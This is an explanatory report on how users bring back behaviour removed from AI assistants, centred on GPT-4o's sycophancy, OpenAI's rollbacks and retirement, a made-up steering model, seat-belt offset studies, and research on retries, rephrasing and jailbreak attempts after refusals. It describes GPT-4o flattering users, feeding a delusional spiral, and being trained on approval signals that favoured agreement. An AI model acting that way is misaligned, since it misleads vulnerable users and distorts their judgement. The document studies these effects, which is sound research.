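# How users restore a behaviour that was removed from an AI assistant, and how to measure it

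## Background: how users and an assistant sustain a behaviour, and what happened to GPT-4o

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model (a program that learns from text how to write text) inside a product that its developer keeps changing. The target behaviour is something the developer wants the assistant to do less, such as flattering people or going along with their delusions. A fix is any change the developer makes to the model, its settings or its availability in order to reduce that behaviour.

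When a developer removes a behaviour from an AI assistant, some users who liked it try to get it back. They reword their requests, write instructions, complain to the company or switch to another model. This makes it hard to say whether a fix worked, because the developer can measure an improvement in the model while some users still get the old kind of reply. The case with the fullest public record is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and later tried more than once to change or replace.

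### Where a fix can act

Training is the deepest way to change an assistant's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes a base model on examples of good replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. A developer can therefore reduce flattery by changing the examples, adding a signal that penalises it, or reducing the weight of a signal that happens to favour it. The developer then has to test and release a new version, and OpenAI made only five major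 updates of this kind to GPT-4o in its first year.

The system prompt, which is text the developer places ahead of every conversation, is quicker to change because editing it takes no retraining. In January 2026 OpenAI used it to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and send some conversations to a different one. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has had a router that picks a model for each request based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* says that OpenAI keeps training the router on live signals, including when users switch models by hand. People who dislike the router's choices may therefore have some influence on where it sends later messages.

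Users write part of an assistant's configuration through custom instructions, stored memories and tone controls. These standing instructions shape every later conversation, and OpenAI has steadily added to them. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with four optional personalities besides the default, and that December users got controls for more or less warmth and enthusiasm. A fix can limit what such settings may change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority in the Model Spec since September 2025 as Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, and nobody can override a root rule in any conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Under the Spec, no custom instruction can switch that rule off, but the Spec describes intended behaviour, and a model may not live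 up to it.

The bluntest way to remove a behaviour is to remove the model from ChatGPT's menu. The model may still be available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, because OpenAI retires models there on a separate schedule.

### How flattery keeps itself going

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister over money. He tells the assistant his side and asks whether he was wrong. The assistant replies that he did what was right for him. He feels surer of himself, thinks the answer was fair, and comes back the next evening.

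By then he has moved from asking whether he was wrong to asking for help with a letter that will make his sister see what she did, which takes the first verdict for granted. Models tend to go along with the framing of a question. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives the example of someone asking why climate change is a hoax, where the answer often accepts the premise instead of correcting it. In the same way, the assistant writes the man's letter, he becomes more certain, and his third request takes even more for granted. This is a feedback loop, in which the assistant's replies change what users ask for, and those requests bring more replies of the same kind. Stored memories may strengthen this loop. OpenAI has seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

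Users can also sustain the behaviour more slowly, by pressing the thumbs-up button. If the developer builds a reward signal from such ratings, and people tend to approve of being agreed with, the next version of the model will tend to agree more, including with users who never wanted it to.

Chandra and colleagues built a Bayesian model of a user who revises beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants, and found that sustained sycophancy can still drive this ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. According to *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how far models encourage one-sided attachment, warning the user about sycophancy was not a sufficient safeguard. The spiral can therefore happen without any lapse of reason, but the model doesn't measure how often it happens to real people. Excessive or badly judged flattery can also work against the spiral by tiring users and putting them off.

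### Do people return to an assistant that flatters them?

The best evidence on how users help sustain a behaviour comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

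Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live model over eight rounds. The researchers had set the model either to affirm users or not to, and the affirming version endorsed them about as often as commercial products do.

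Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In both the imagined disputes and the live chat, they trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. After the live chat, those who had talked to the flattering model also felt about one point more "in the right" about the dispute on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

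Participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests the man with the letter would not discount the praise, because he wouldn't see it as praise. In one experiment, researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the flattery changed their view of the dispute just as much.

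Participants said after a single session that they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the 13% may come from not wanting to be told off again rather than from a taste for flattery. The team did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Nobody measured whether the next request was more slanted than the last, which is the step that would complete the feedback loop.

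*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also provides a little evidence about the return step. In its experiments, people who had shared their feelings with a chatbot became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. However, they made that choice immediately afterwards, and the effect is one of emotional support in general, not of flattery.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o

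GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep it.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, a Thursday and Friday. The update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive, and it included changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and newer data. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's description, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

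In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the update's changes together had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. So the slower path of the loop has probably occurred in at least one real product. The checks before launch did not catch the problem. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, roughly as one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' results. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

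OpenAI promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to give users more control over the assistant's personality. These remedies conflict somewhat, since a person who misses the flattery can use that control to work against the training and prompts. The model still had faults after the rollback. In early August OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

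On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o, and removed GPT-4o and several other older models without a notice period. OpenAI said it wanted to replace a confusing menu with one system that picks the right model by itself. It also said that it had dealt with the "sycophancy problem" and made GPT-5 less agreeable, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Because the replacement changed both how models were selected and how agreeable the default model was, anyone who uses it to study how people react to less flattery has to separate the two effects. The automatic switching between models also broke down for part of the first day, and some of the early complaints may have been about that. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the failure made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

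The complaints quickly brought GPT-4o back. On 8 August Altman promised to restore it for Plus subscribers. It reappeared over the weekend behind a setting for older models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*, and by 12 August it was in the main menu for all paying users. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI later said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

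On 15 August OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, because users had found it too reserved. OpenAI distinguished warmth, such as a brief "good question", from sycophancy, and said its internal evaluations showed no increase in sycophancy.

After the next change, users could still select GPT-4o, but another model could write some of the replies within a chat. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that these models follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to persuade to break them. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that tests had begun. In a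 statement that Willison (2025) posted on 28 September, Turley wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave three reasons, none of them sycophancy: newer models now offered the personality, creative support and customisation that people had asked for; nearly all use had moved to GPT-5.2; and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

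The retirement went ahead on that date, 641 days after the release. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that customers build within ChatGPT. The model also stayed available through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that had followed the updates in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version that Wu could still find there dated from November 2024.

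## What it means for users to rebuild a loop

Users got GPT-4o back in August 2025 by complaining. That alone doesn't show that they went back to the old pattern of flattery and ever more slanted requests, since some of them only wanted to finish a piece of work with a familiar tool. Users have rebuilt a loop when three conditions hold:

- The fix had a direct effect, meaning that people who went on exactly as before would have got less of the target behaviour.
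- Users changed what they do because of the fix.
- The assistant's replies again change what users ask for, and those requests bring more of the target behaviour.

After a fix, the man who quarrelled with his sister over money asks the assistant his usual question, and it points out that she may have had a case. He dislikes this and adds that he needs someone on his side tonight, and the assistant agrees with him again. The target behaviour has come back through a workaround (something a user does within the same service to get it back). If he then feels better and rings his sister, this is only a recurrence, because the behaviour led to nothing further. He has rebuilt the loop if he returns the next evening with a request that takes it as settled that he was right, gets a letter that does the same, and continues on that basis.

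When flattery merely recurs, without a loop, a user who wants ten flattering replies has to steer the assistant ten times or give it a standing instruction. In a loop, each flattering reply helps to produce the next slanted request, so one workaround may start a long run. The user may even stop needing the workaround, because their later requests are already slanted. A count of flattering replies can't distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator has to examine the order of requests and replies.

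To count as rebuilding a loop, users must also be acting because of the fix. People often reword their requests, and a user who would have written the same new instruction anyway isn't responding to the fix. Users also haven't rebuilt a loop if the developer retrains the model and flattery returns by accident.

### How much can users undo?

The arithmetic model below is invented for illustration, and its numbers are made up rather than fitted to data.

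Measure the target behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. A user wants level w and the assistant's default gives d. The user can add steering p, for instance by rewording requests, and then gets d + p. Missing the wanted level is unpleasant and steering is a bother, so the user chooses the p that minimises

(w − d − p)² + c·p²

where c is the cost of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = (w − d)/(1 + c). The level the user ends up with is therefore

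d + p = (c·d + w)/(1 + c).

Suppose w is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Before the fix, the default is also 0.8, so the user has no reason to steer. The developer then cuts the default to 0.2. If the user still didn't steer, the realised level would fall by 0.6, which is the direct effect. But this user adds 0.4 of steering and ends up at 0.6, so the level falls by only 0.2. The offset share is the fraction of the direct effect that the user undoes, which here is two thirds. In this model it is always 1/(1 + c), because each unit the developer takes off the default lowers the realised level by only c/(1 + c).

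Cutting the default further doesn't help much, since the same user would still get 0.53 with a default of zero. The effort that steering takes, c, makes more difference. At c = 3, the original fix would leave the user at 0.35, with an offset share of one quarter. If steering took no effort, the user would go straight back to 0.8. A tone control in a settings menu presumably lowers c.

However, the offset share can be high even when people aren't restoring flattery. For example, a user who always wanted a flattery level of 0.5 might have told the assistant to be blunter when the default was 0.8, which brought her level down to 0.6. When the developer cuts the default to 0.5, she deletes her instruction because she no longer needs it. If she had kept it, her level would have been 0.3, so the direct effect of the cut is 0.3, but her level falls by only 0.1. Her offset share is also two thirds,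 although she hasn't restored any flattery.

The model leaves out several factors. Users can steer only so far, and if they can add at most 0.1, the offset share in the first example falls to one sixth. Some people also give up, and many may never start, because finding out how to steer takes effort before it brings any benefit. If half of users do nothing and half behave like the first user, the average level after the fix is 0.4, although no user is at that level. Learning can increase the offset over time, because someone who has found a phrase that works can reuse it with little effort.

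The model's biggest omission is that it keeps w fixed, although people may get used to what they receive. If w drifts a little each week towards the level the user actually gets, it falls from 0.8 towards 0.2 in the example, and the steering fades too. If flattery instead increases the appetite for flattery, w rises. The third condition is about this kind of dependence on earlier replies, so the model can describe a workaround but not a rebuilt loop.

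### Policy resistance

The user in the model compares what he gets with what he wants and corrects part of the gap. System dynamics, the study of how feedback shapes what systems do over time, treats this kind of correction as the source of policy resistance. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2008) describes several actors who each try to move the same quantity towards their own goal. When one of them succeeds in moving it, the others try harder, and the quantity ends up close to where it began while everyone works to keep it there.

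Her example is Romania, whose government abruptly banned abortion for women under 45 in 1967 because it wanted more births. The birth rate soon tripled, then slowly fell nearly to its previous level, mostly through dangerous illegal abortions, which tripled the maternal mortality rate. Anyone who had judged the policy in its first year would have called it a success. The workaround also did serious harm that the original behaviour had not, and an offset share alone would not measure that harm.

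Users who push back against a fix create policy resistance, but they rebuild the loop only if their pushing restarts the circle of flattery and slanted requests. That circle is a reinforcing loop, in which each round adds to the one before. Policy resistance, by contrast, comes from what Meadows calls balancing loops, which hold a system near somebody's goal.

### Compensating behaviour

Economists have argued about a similar response since the 1970s, mostly over cars. If a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, a driver may go faster. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking after the United States began to regulate car safety. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said that the 1966 rules had caused more accidents but milder ones, leaving the number of drivers killed unchanged,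 which would be an offset share of one. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarised his claim differently, as lives saved inside cars and lost outside them.

Most of the later seat-belt evidence suggests that the offset is smaller than that. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than the federal safety agency had estimated, but found no significant support for compensating behaviour. A disappointing result can mean only that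 the engineers' estimate was too high, and the same could be true of a developer's estimate for a fix.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended Cohen and Einav's data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Most of the analyses showed no such increase, though a few specifications did.

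Peltzman now calls his 1975 work "primitive". He says his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. That seems fair, because some cases do show a large response. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire cars with airbags or antilock brakes, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they had no record of driving speeds, and their sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a real reduction in injuries.

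*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) reports a more direct measurement. Evans and a colleague asked drivers waiting at a junction to judge the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave the drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset share of 74%.

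Evans writes the general relation as

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

where the expected change assumes that people go on as before. The expected change is the direct effect, and the offset share is −f. In the steering model f always lies between −1 and 0, but Evans found reports of values on either side of that range. In one large study of pedestrian crossings, cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing, where the city had painted a crosswalk as where it hadn't. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. At the other end, after the United States lowered its speed limit to 55 miles per hour in 1974, crash rates also fell on roads that the change did not affect, though so much else was happening at the time that Evans wouldn't credit the limit with confidence.

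The effect of a fix to an assistant could also fall outside the range. The fix might prompt users who had never written an instruction to learn how, and they could end up with more flattery than they started with. A less flattering assistant might also lead people to ask fairer questions, which would add to the direct effect. People also have to notice a change before they can respond to it. Evans expected f to be very close to zero for the beams hidden inside car doors, and the same may be true of a small, unannounced reduction in flattery.

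He also disliked the term "compensation" because it implies a motive before anyone has established one. The three conditions for a rebuilt loop avoid this by describing only what people do.

The numbers from seat-belt studies don't carry over to AI assistants because the motives differ. A driver who speeds up wants to arrive sooner, and the added danger is a side effect, whereas a user who restores flattery wants what the fix removed. The offset may well be larger than in any seat-belt study for users who liked the target behaviour, and there may be none for the many who never cared about it.

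### Four hard cases

A novelist finds that her assistant has turned curt since the last update, so she writes an instruction asking it to be warm when they discuss her drafts, and the old tone returns. If the developer wanted the update to reduce flattery, she has not restored the behaviour it targeted, because warmth and flattery are different, a distinction OpenAI also draws. But if the assistant begins to praise every chapter, she might stop asking what is wrong with the book and ask only for help finding a publisher. The praise would then be shaping her requests. An evaluator would need to read more than the instruction to tell which had happened.

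Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and the assistant refuses because a recent fix has made it more careful about overdoses. She explains her job and asks again, and it answers. Her second message is a response to the fix, and from the outside it looks just like an attempt to get round a refusal. But the developer wanted to stop the assistant from helping people harm themselves, not to keep dosage information from nurses, so she has corrected a mistake. Nothing in the answer leads her to ask for something worse, so there is no loop. A measure that counts her as part of the offset makes the fix look weaker than it is.

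The man in a delusional spiral is the clearest example of a user rebuilding a loop. He believes he has discovered a hidden pattern in prime numbers that governments are suppressing. After the fix, the assistant suggests he show his work to a mathematician. He tells it to stop being closed-minded, it goes back to agreeing, and each agreement leads him to bring it a bolder claim the next day. All three conditions hold. Like many of Cheng and colleagues' participants, he probably wouldn't see the agreement as flattery, so asking users whether they have restored the target behaviour is a poor way to find such cases.

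In the last case, a user misses something that the fix didn't change. Many people who campaigned for GPT-4o said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model from the generation in between, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripted conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely teenager looking for an AI friend. Each model went through every script five times, for 2,100 replies in total. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, using clinical scoring guides.

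| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat worse at staying out of matters that need a professional. Some gaps were much larger at particular points in a conversation than on average. In the script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

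If these results are right, there was no direct effect on empathy, so a user who tells a newer model to be more empathetic is making up for a loss that didn't happen and has no loop to rebuild. The offset share is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Her instruction may still have an effect, such as making the assistant more empathetic than GPT-4o would have been.

The results have several limitations. The first author's company built the scoring system, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The scripted users couldn't react to what a model wrote, so the study couldn't have shown a loop. It also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5. Most importantly here, none of the six dimensions was flattery or warmth. OpenAI conceded that GPT-5 had been too reserved, so the campaigners may have lost something real but misnamed it.

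Another explanation, from Keeman and Keeman, is that GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people may have remembered its best moments and forgotten the rest. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and it has no comparable following, which they attribute to how few people used it for conversation. They didn't study real users, so this remains a guess.

### Is it a failure if users choose it?

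Someone who asks for a warm tone and gets one has used the product as its developer intended. OpenAI built the tone controls, and on this view it would be odd to say that every use of them undermines the fix. In the steering model, when the default drops to 0.2, a user who wants 0.8 and does nothing has a loss of 0.36, the squared gap. Steering reduces the total loss, including effort, to 0.12. The workaround is an improvement by the user's own standards, and a developer who blocked it would have to explain why it knows better than the user.

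Meadows also gives a practical reason to go along with users. A powerful actor can overpower resistance while it keeps up the pressure, but this causes resentment and risks a sudden reversal. She recommends dropping policies that don't work and looking for a goal everyone can share. Peltzman's remark that regulation "doesn't take the basic incentive away" applies here, since a person who is lonely or unsure of himself before a fix will still be so after it.

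But this argument takes w as given. If months of flattery taught someone to want 0.8, meeting that want doesn't show that he is better off. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, making the attachment itself a safety problem. In Meadows's similar account of addiction, a quick remedy relieves the symptom while the person's own ability to deal with the problem weakens, so he needs more of the remedy. Agreement from an assistant may work this way for a man who could otherwise have talked to his sister.

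The sister also has an interest, but the sum that the user minimises doesn't include it. In Robertson's summary of Peltzman, drivers' choices harmed pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to apologise after flattering chats, which is also bad for whoever is waiting for the apology.

The argument from choice seems to hold for the novelist but not for the man with the prime numbers. She knows what she is asking for, she wanted it before any assistant gave it to her, and she is the one who loses out if her book suffers. He doesn't know what he is asking for, and he probably didn't want it until an assistant gave it to him. Most users will be harder to classify, and a developer usually can't see where a user's wish came from.

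Whether a user restoring the behaviour counts as a failure also depends on what the fix was for. If the developer only wanted to stop the assistant flattering people who had never asked for it, a user who turns the flattery back on is not a failure. If the developer wanted to protect people whose judgement the flattery was distorting, those people have the strongest motive to undo the fix, and a good average result could hide that it missed them. OpenAI's rules reflect both aims, since users may adjust the tone but may not switch off the rule against encouraging emotional reliance.

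Making GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic was arguably an attempt to find the kind of shared goal Meadows recommends. The change gives users who missed the warmth less reason to steer the model, but it does little for users who want to be told they are right.

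## Rephrasing, resending and trying to get round a refusal

The simplest workaround is to try again, which takes seconds and doesn't require opening a settings menu. Most of the evidence on what users do after a reply they dislike is about refusals, because researchers can find those in logs fairly easily. A reply that is only less flattering than last month's is much harder to spot, so the figures here are only indirect evidence about flattery.

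### Four moves after an unwanted reply

A nurse asks an assistant for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and it refuses to answer. If she then explains that she is checking a prescription on her ward, she is clarifying, or adding information that changes what a good answer would be. If she asks the same thing in other words, she is rephrasing, and if she sends the same words again, she is resending. Deliberate evasion, often called jailbreaking, is an attempt to get something the user knows the assistant is meant to withhold, by misleading it about the request or getting it to set its rules aside. Whether a message counts as evasion depends on the user's intent, which logs don't record.

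Researchers classify these moves differently. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) separates reformulations, which keep the meaning of a query, from repairs, which correct a misunderstanding, and from restarts, in which the user begins a new conversation. Researchers also use "clarification" in two opposite senses. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), it means that the user asks the assistant for something missing from its reply. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) has separate tags for asking for a clarification and providing one, and only the second applies to the nurse.

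Resending is the easiest move to detect, since a program only has to compare two texts, but it is harder to know why somebody did it. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined about 100,000 requests to a code-editing tool, where refusals are presumably rare. Roughly 7% repeated the previous prompt, even after the researchers excluded cases where the developer had moved to a distant part of the code. They also checked by hand about 130 pairs of prompts for the same region of code, and around half of the pairs were for different tasks. An evaluator who counts resends after refusals therefore needs to know how often people resend when nothing has been refused.

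Rephrasing can be hard to tell apart from resending or from ordinary conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives two examples of what it calls a re-attempt without feedback. One user repeated a request about phone wallpaper with only the word "Best" added. Another, who had already received two batches of summer camp ideas, asked for 20 more. The first user was probably dissatisfied, but the second may have liked the ideas and wanted a longer list.

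Users may rephrase often even when a product works well. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) compared two ways of using a design tool, a searchable gallery and a chat assistant. The reformulation rate was 33.1% in the gallery and 44.4% in the chat. Gallery users mostly reworded a search because the results were irrelevant, whereas chat users mostly wanted to adjust what the assistant had just made, such as by making it bluer. Follow-up messages are also common in general. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found at least one in 61.5% of the conversations it collected.

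Evasion is the behaviour that classifiers most easily confuse with other things. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025) sorted 2.2 million logged conversations by how toxic the messages were. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's messages passed a toxicity threshold, and as a failed one if only the user's did. By this rule, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

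They ignored intent because it is so hard to measure, but this causes serious misclassification. Someone who swears at the assistant over a broken spreadsheet counts as a failed jailbreaker, while a politely worded jailbreak attempt counts as normal use. Some of the conversations also came from participants at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The 5% is best read as a rate of toxic conversation in these particular collections.

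### Does a refusal make people stop?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how much a refusal lowers the chance that a user writes again. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever reply they get, so simply comparing conversations with and without a refusal exaggerates its effect. With Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the gap was only 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. A proper experiment would require a company to answer some dangerous requests on purpose, and nobody can run one on a model that has been withdrawn.

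A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In the logs of one GPT-4 version, an identical request for a story synopsis appeared in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Such cases make it possible to compare what users do after a refusal with what they do after an answer. Because the requests are the same, any difference is more likely to come from the refusal itself.

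Kireyev applied this idea to 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, taken from two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M was recorded on a site where people try out models, and WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Some models appear in more than one sample, so there are 19 cases. Another language model judged whether the assistant's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Kireyev kept only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, since models seldom refuse the rest.

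As a first step, Kireyev paired prompts the model had refused with answered prompts that were close to them in meaning and risk score, and compared how often the two groups of users wrote again. To compare meanings, software turned each opening message into 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for messages with similar meanings. This method is easy to understand, but it excludes every conversation that has no close match.

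The main estimate keeps them all and weights them instead. For each prompt, statistical models trained on other conversations predict e, the chance that the assistant refuses, and m, the chance that the user writes again if it answers. Let Y be 1 if the user did write again and 0 if not, and let R be the number of refusals. The effect of a refusal is then

(1/R) × [ Σ over refusals of (Y − m) − Σ over answers of (e/(1 − e)) × (Y − m) ]

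The first sum compares what people did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. In one of the nine refused requests for the synopsis, m was 0.29 and the user didn't write again, so that conversation contributes −0.29. The second sum corrects for errors in m, using conversations where the model answered and we know whether the user wrote again. It gives more weight to answered prompts that look like refused ones. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance has a weight of one ninth. The result should be about right if either the predictions of refusal or the predictions of writing again are good.

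The estimate was reasonably precise in 13 of the 19 cases. In seven of those 13, a refusal lowered re-engagement, by amounts ranging from 2.9 points for GPT-4o, in a sample chosen for risky prompts, to 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. In the other six of the 13, Kireyev couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

Effects measured in percentage points are slightly awkward to compare here, because in some cases hardly anyone writes again even after an answer. The study's analysis of labelling errors implies that refusals cut re-engagement by 24 to 51% in relative terms in the seven cases. It also implies that only about 2% of users of GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the study, would have written again in the same conversation after an answer. Kireyev found no effect for that model, but a refusal could hardly lower a rate that was already so small, so this isn't good evidence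 that people now take refusals calmly. Across three successive GPT-4 versions, the effect fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. This could suggest that people were getting used to refusals, but the margins of error overlap and the users weren't the same.

The method assumes that a refused prompt and the answered prompt matched to it don't differ in any important way once they are similar in meaning and risk. Unusual phrasing could break this assumption if it both made refusals more likely and was more common among certain kinds of users. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor like this would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different model as judge, the large effects remained, but some small ones were no longer significant.

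The study's bigger limits are the models and users it covers. The models date from 2023 to the first half of 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Kireyev describes the users as enthusiasts and testers and warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. The effect of a refusal also varied with the users. With the same GPT-4o, it was a drop of 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample.

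Someone who meets a chance refusal may have had an answer to the same question yesterday and may get one tomorrow, whereas after a fix the refusals continue. If refusals continue, people might try harder at first and then give up, or they might learn a workaround. A study of single refusals can't show either pattern.

### What people write when they carry on

An appendix to the study covers the users who wrote again. A language model sorted 3,046 messages that followed a refusal and, for comparison, 2,000 that followed an answer. The table leaves out empty messages.

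| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases the request (after an answer, also refines it) | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to get round the model's rules | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint without a retry | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The first two rows add up to 78% after a refusal and 89% after an answer, so the 78% is not strong evidence that people push back. The total is high after an answer because people go on to refine a request that is going well. The rows that distinguish a refusal are evasion, whose share is three times as high as after an answer, and complaints, whose share is eight times as high. Even these comparisons are rough, because the refused prompts were riskier to begin with and Kireyev didn't match them to the answered ones for this part of the analysis.

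Kireyev concludes that people who write again after a refusal are mostly pressing the same request. That may be too harsh on some of them, since the first row includes both the nurse who explains her job and a person who just hopes to get a better reply by chance.

The table describes only a small share of the people who were refused. Of the 22,242 refusals in the 13 cases, about 14% led to another message in the same conversation, about 7% to a retry or a rephrased request, and a little over 2% to an evasion attempt. This may partly reassure developers who worry that every refusal sets off a struggle, although people may also keep trying elsewhere.

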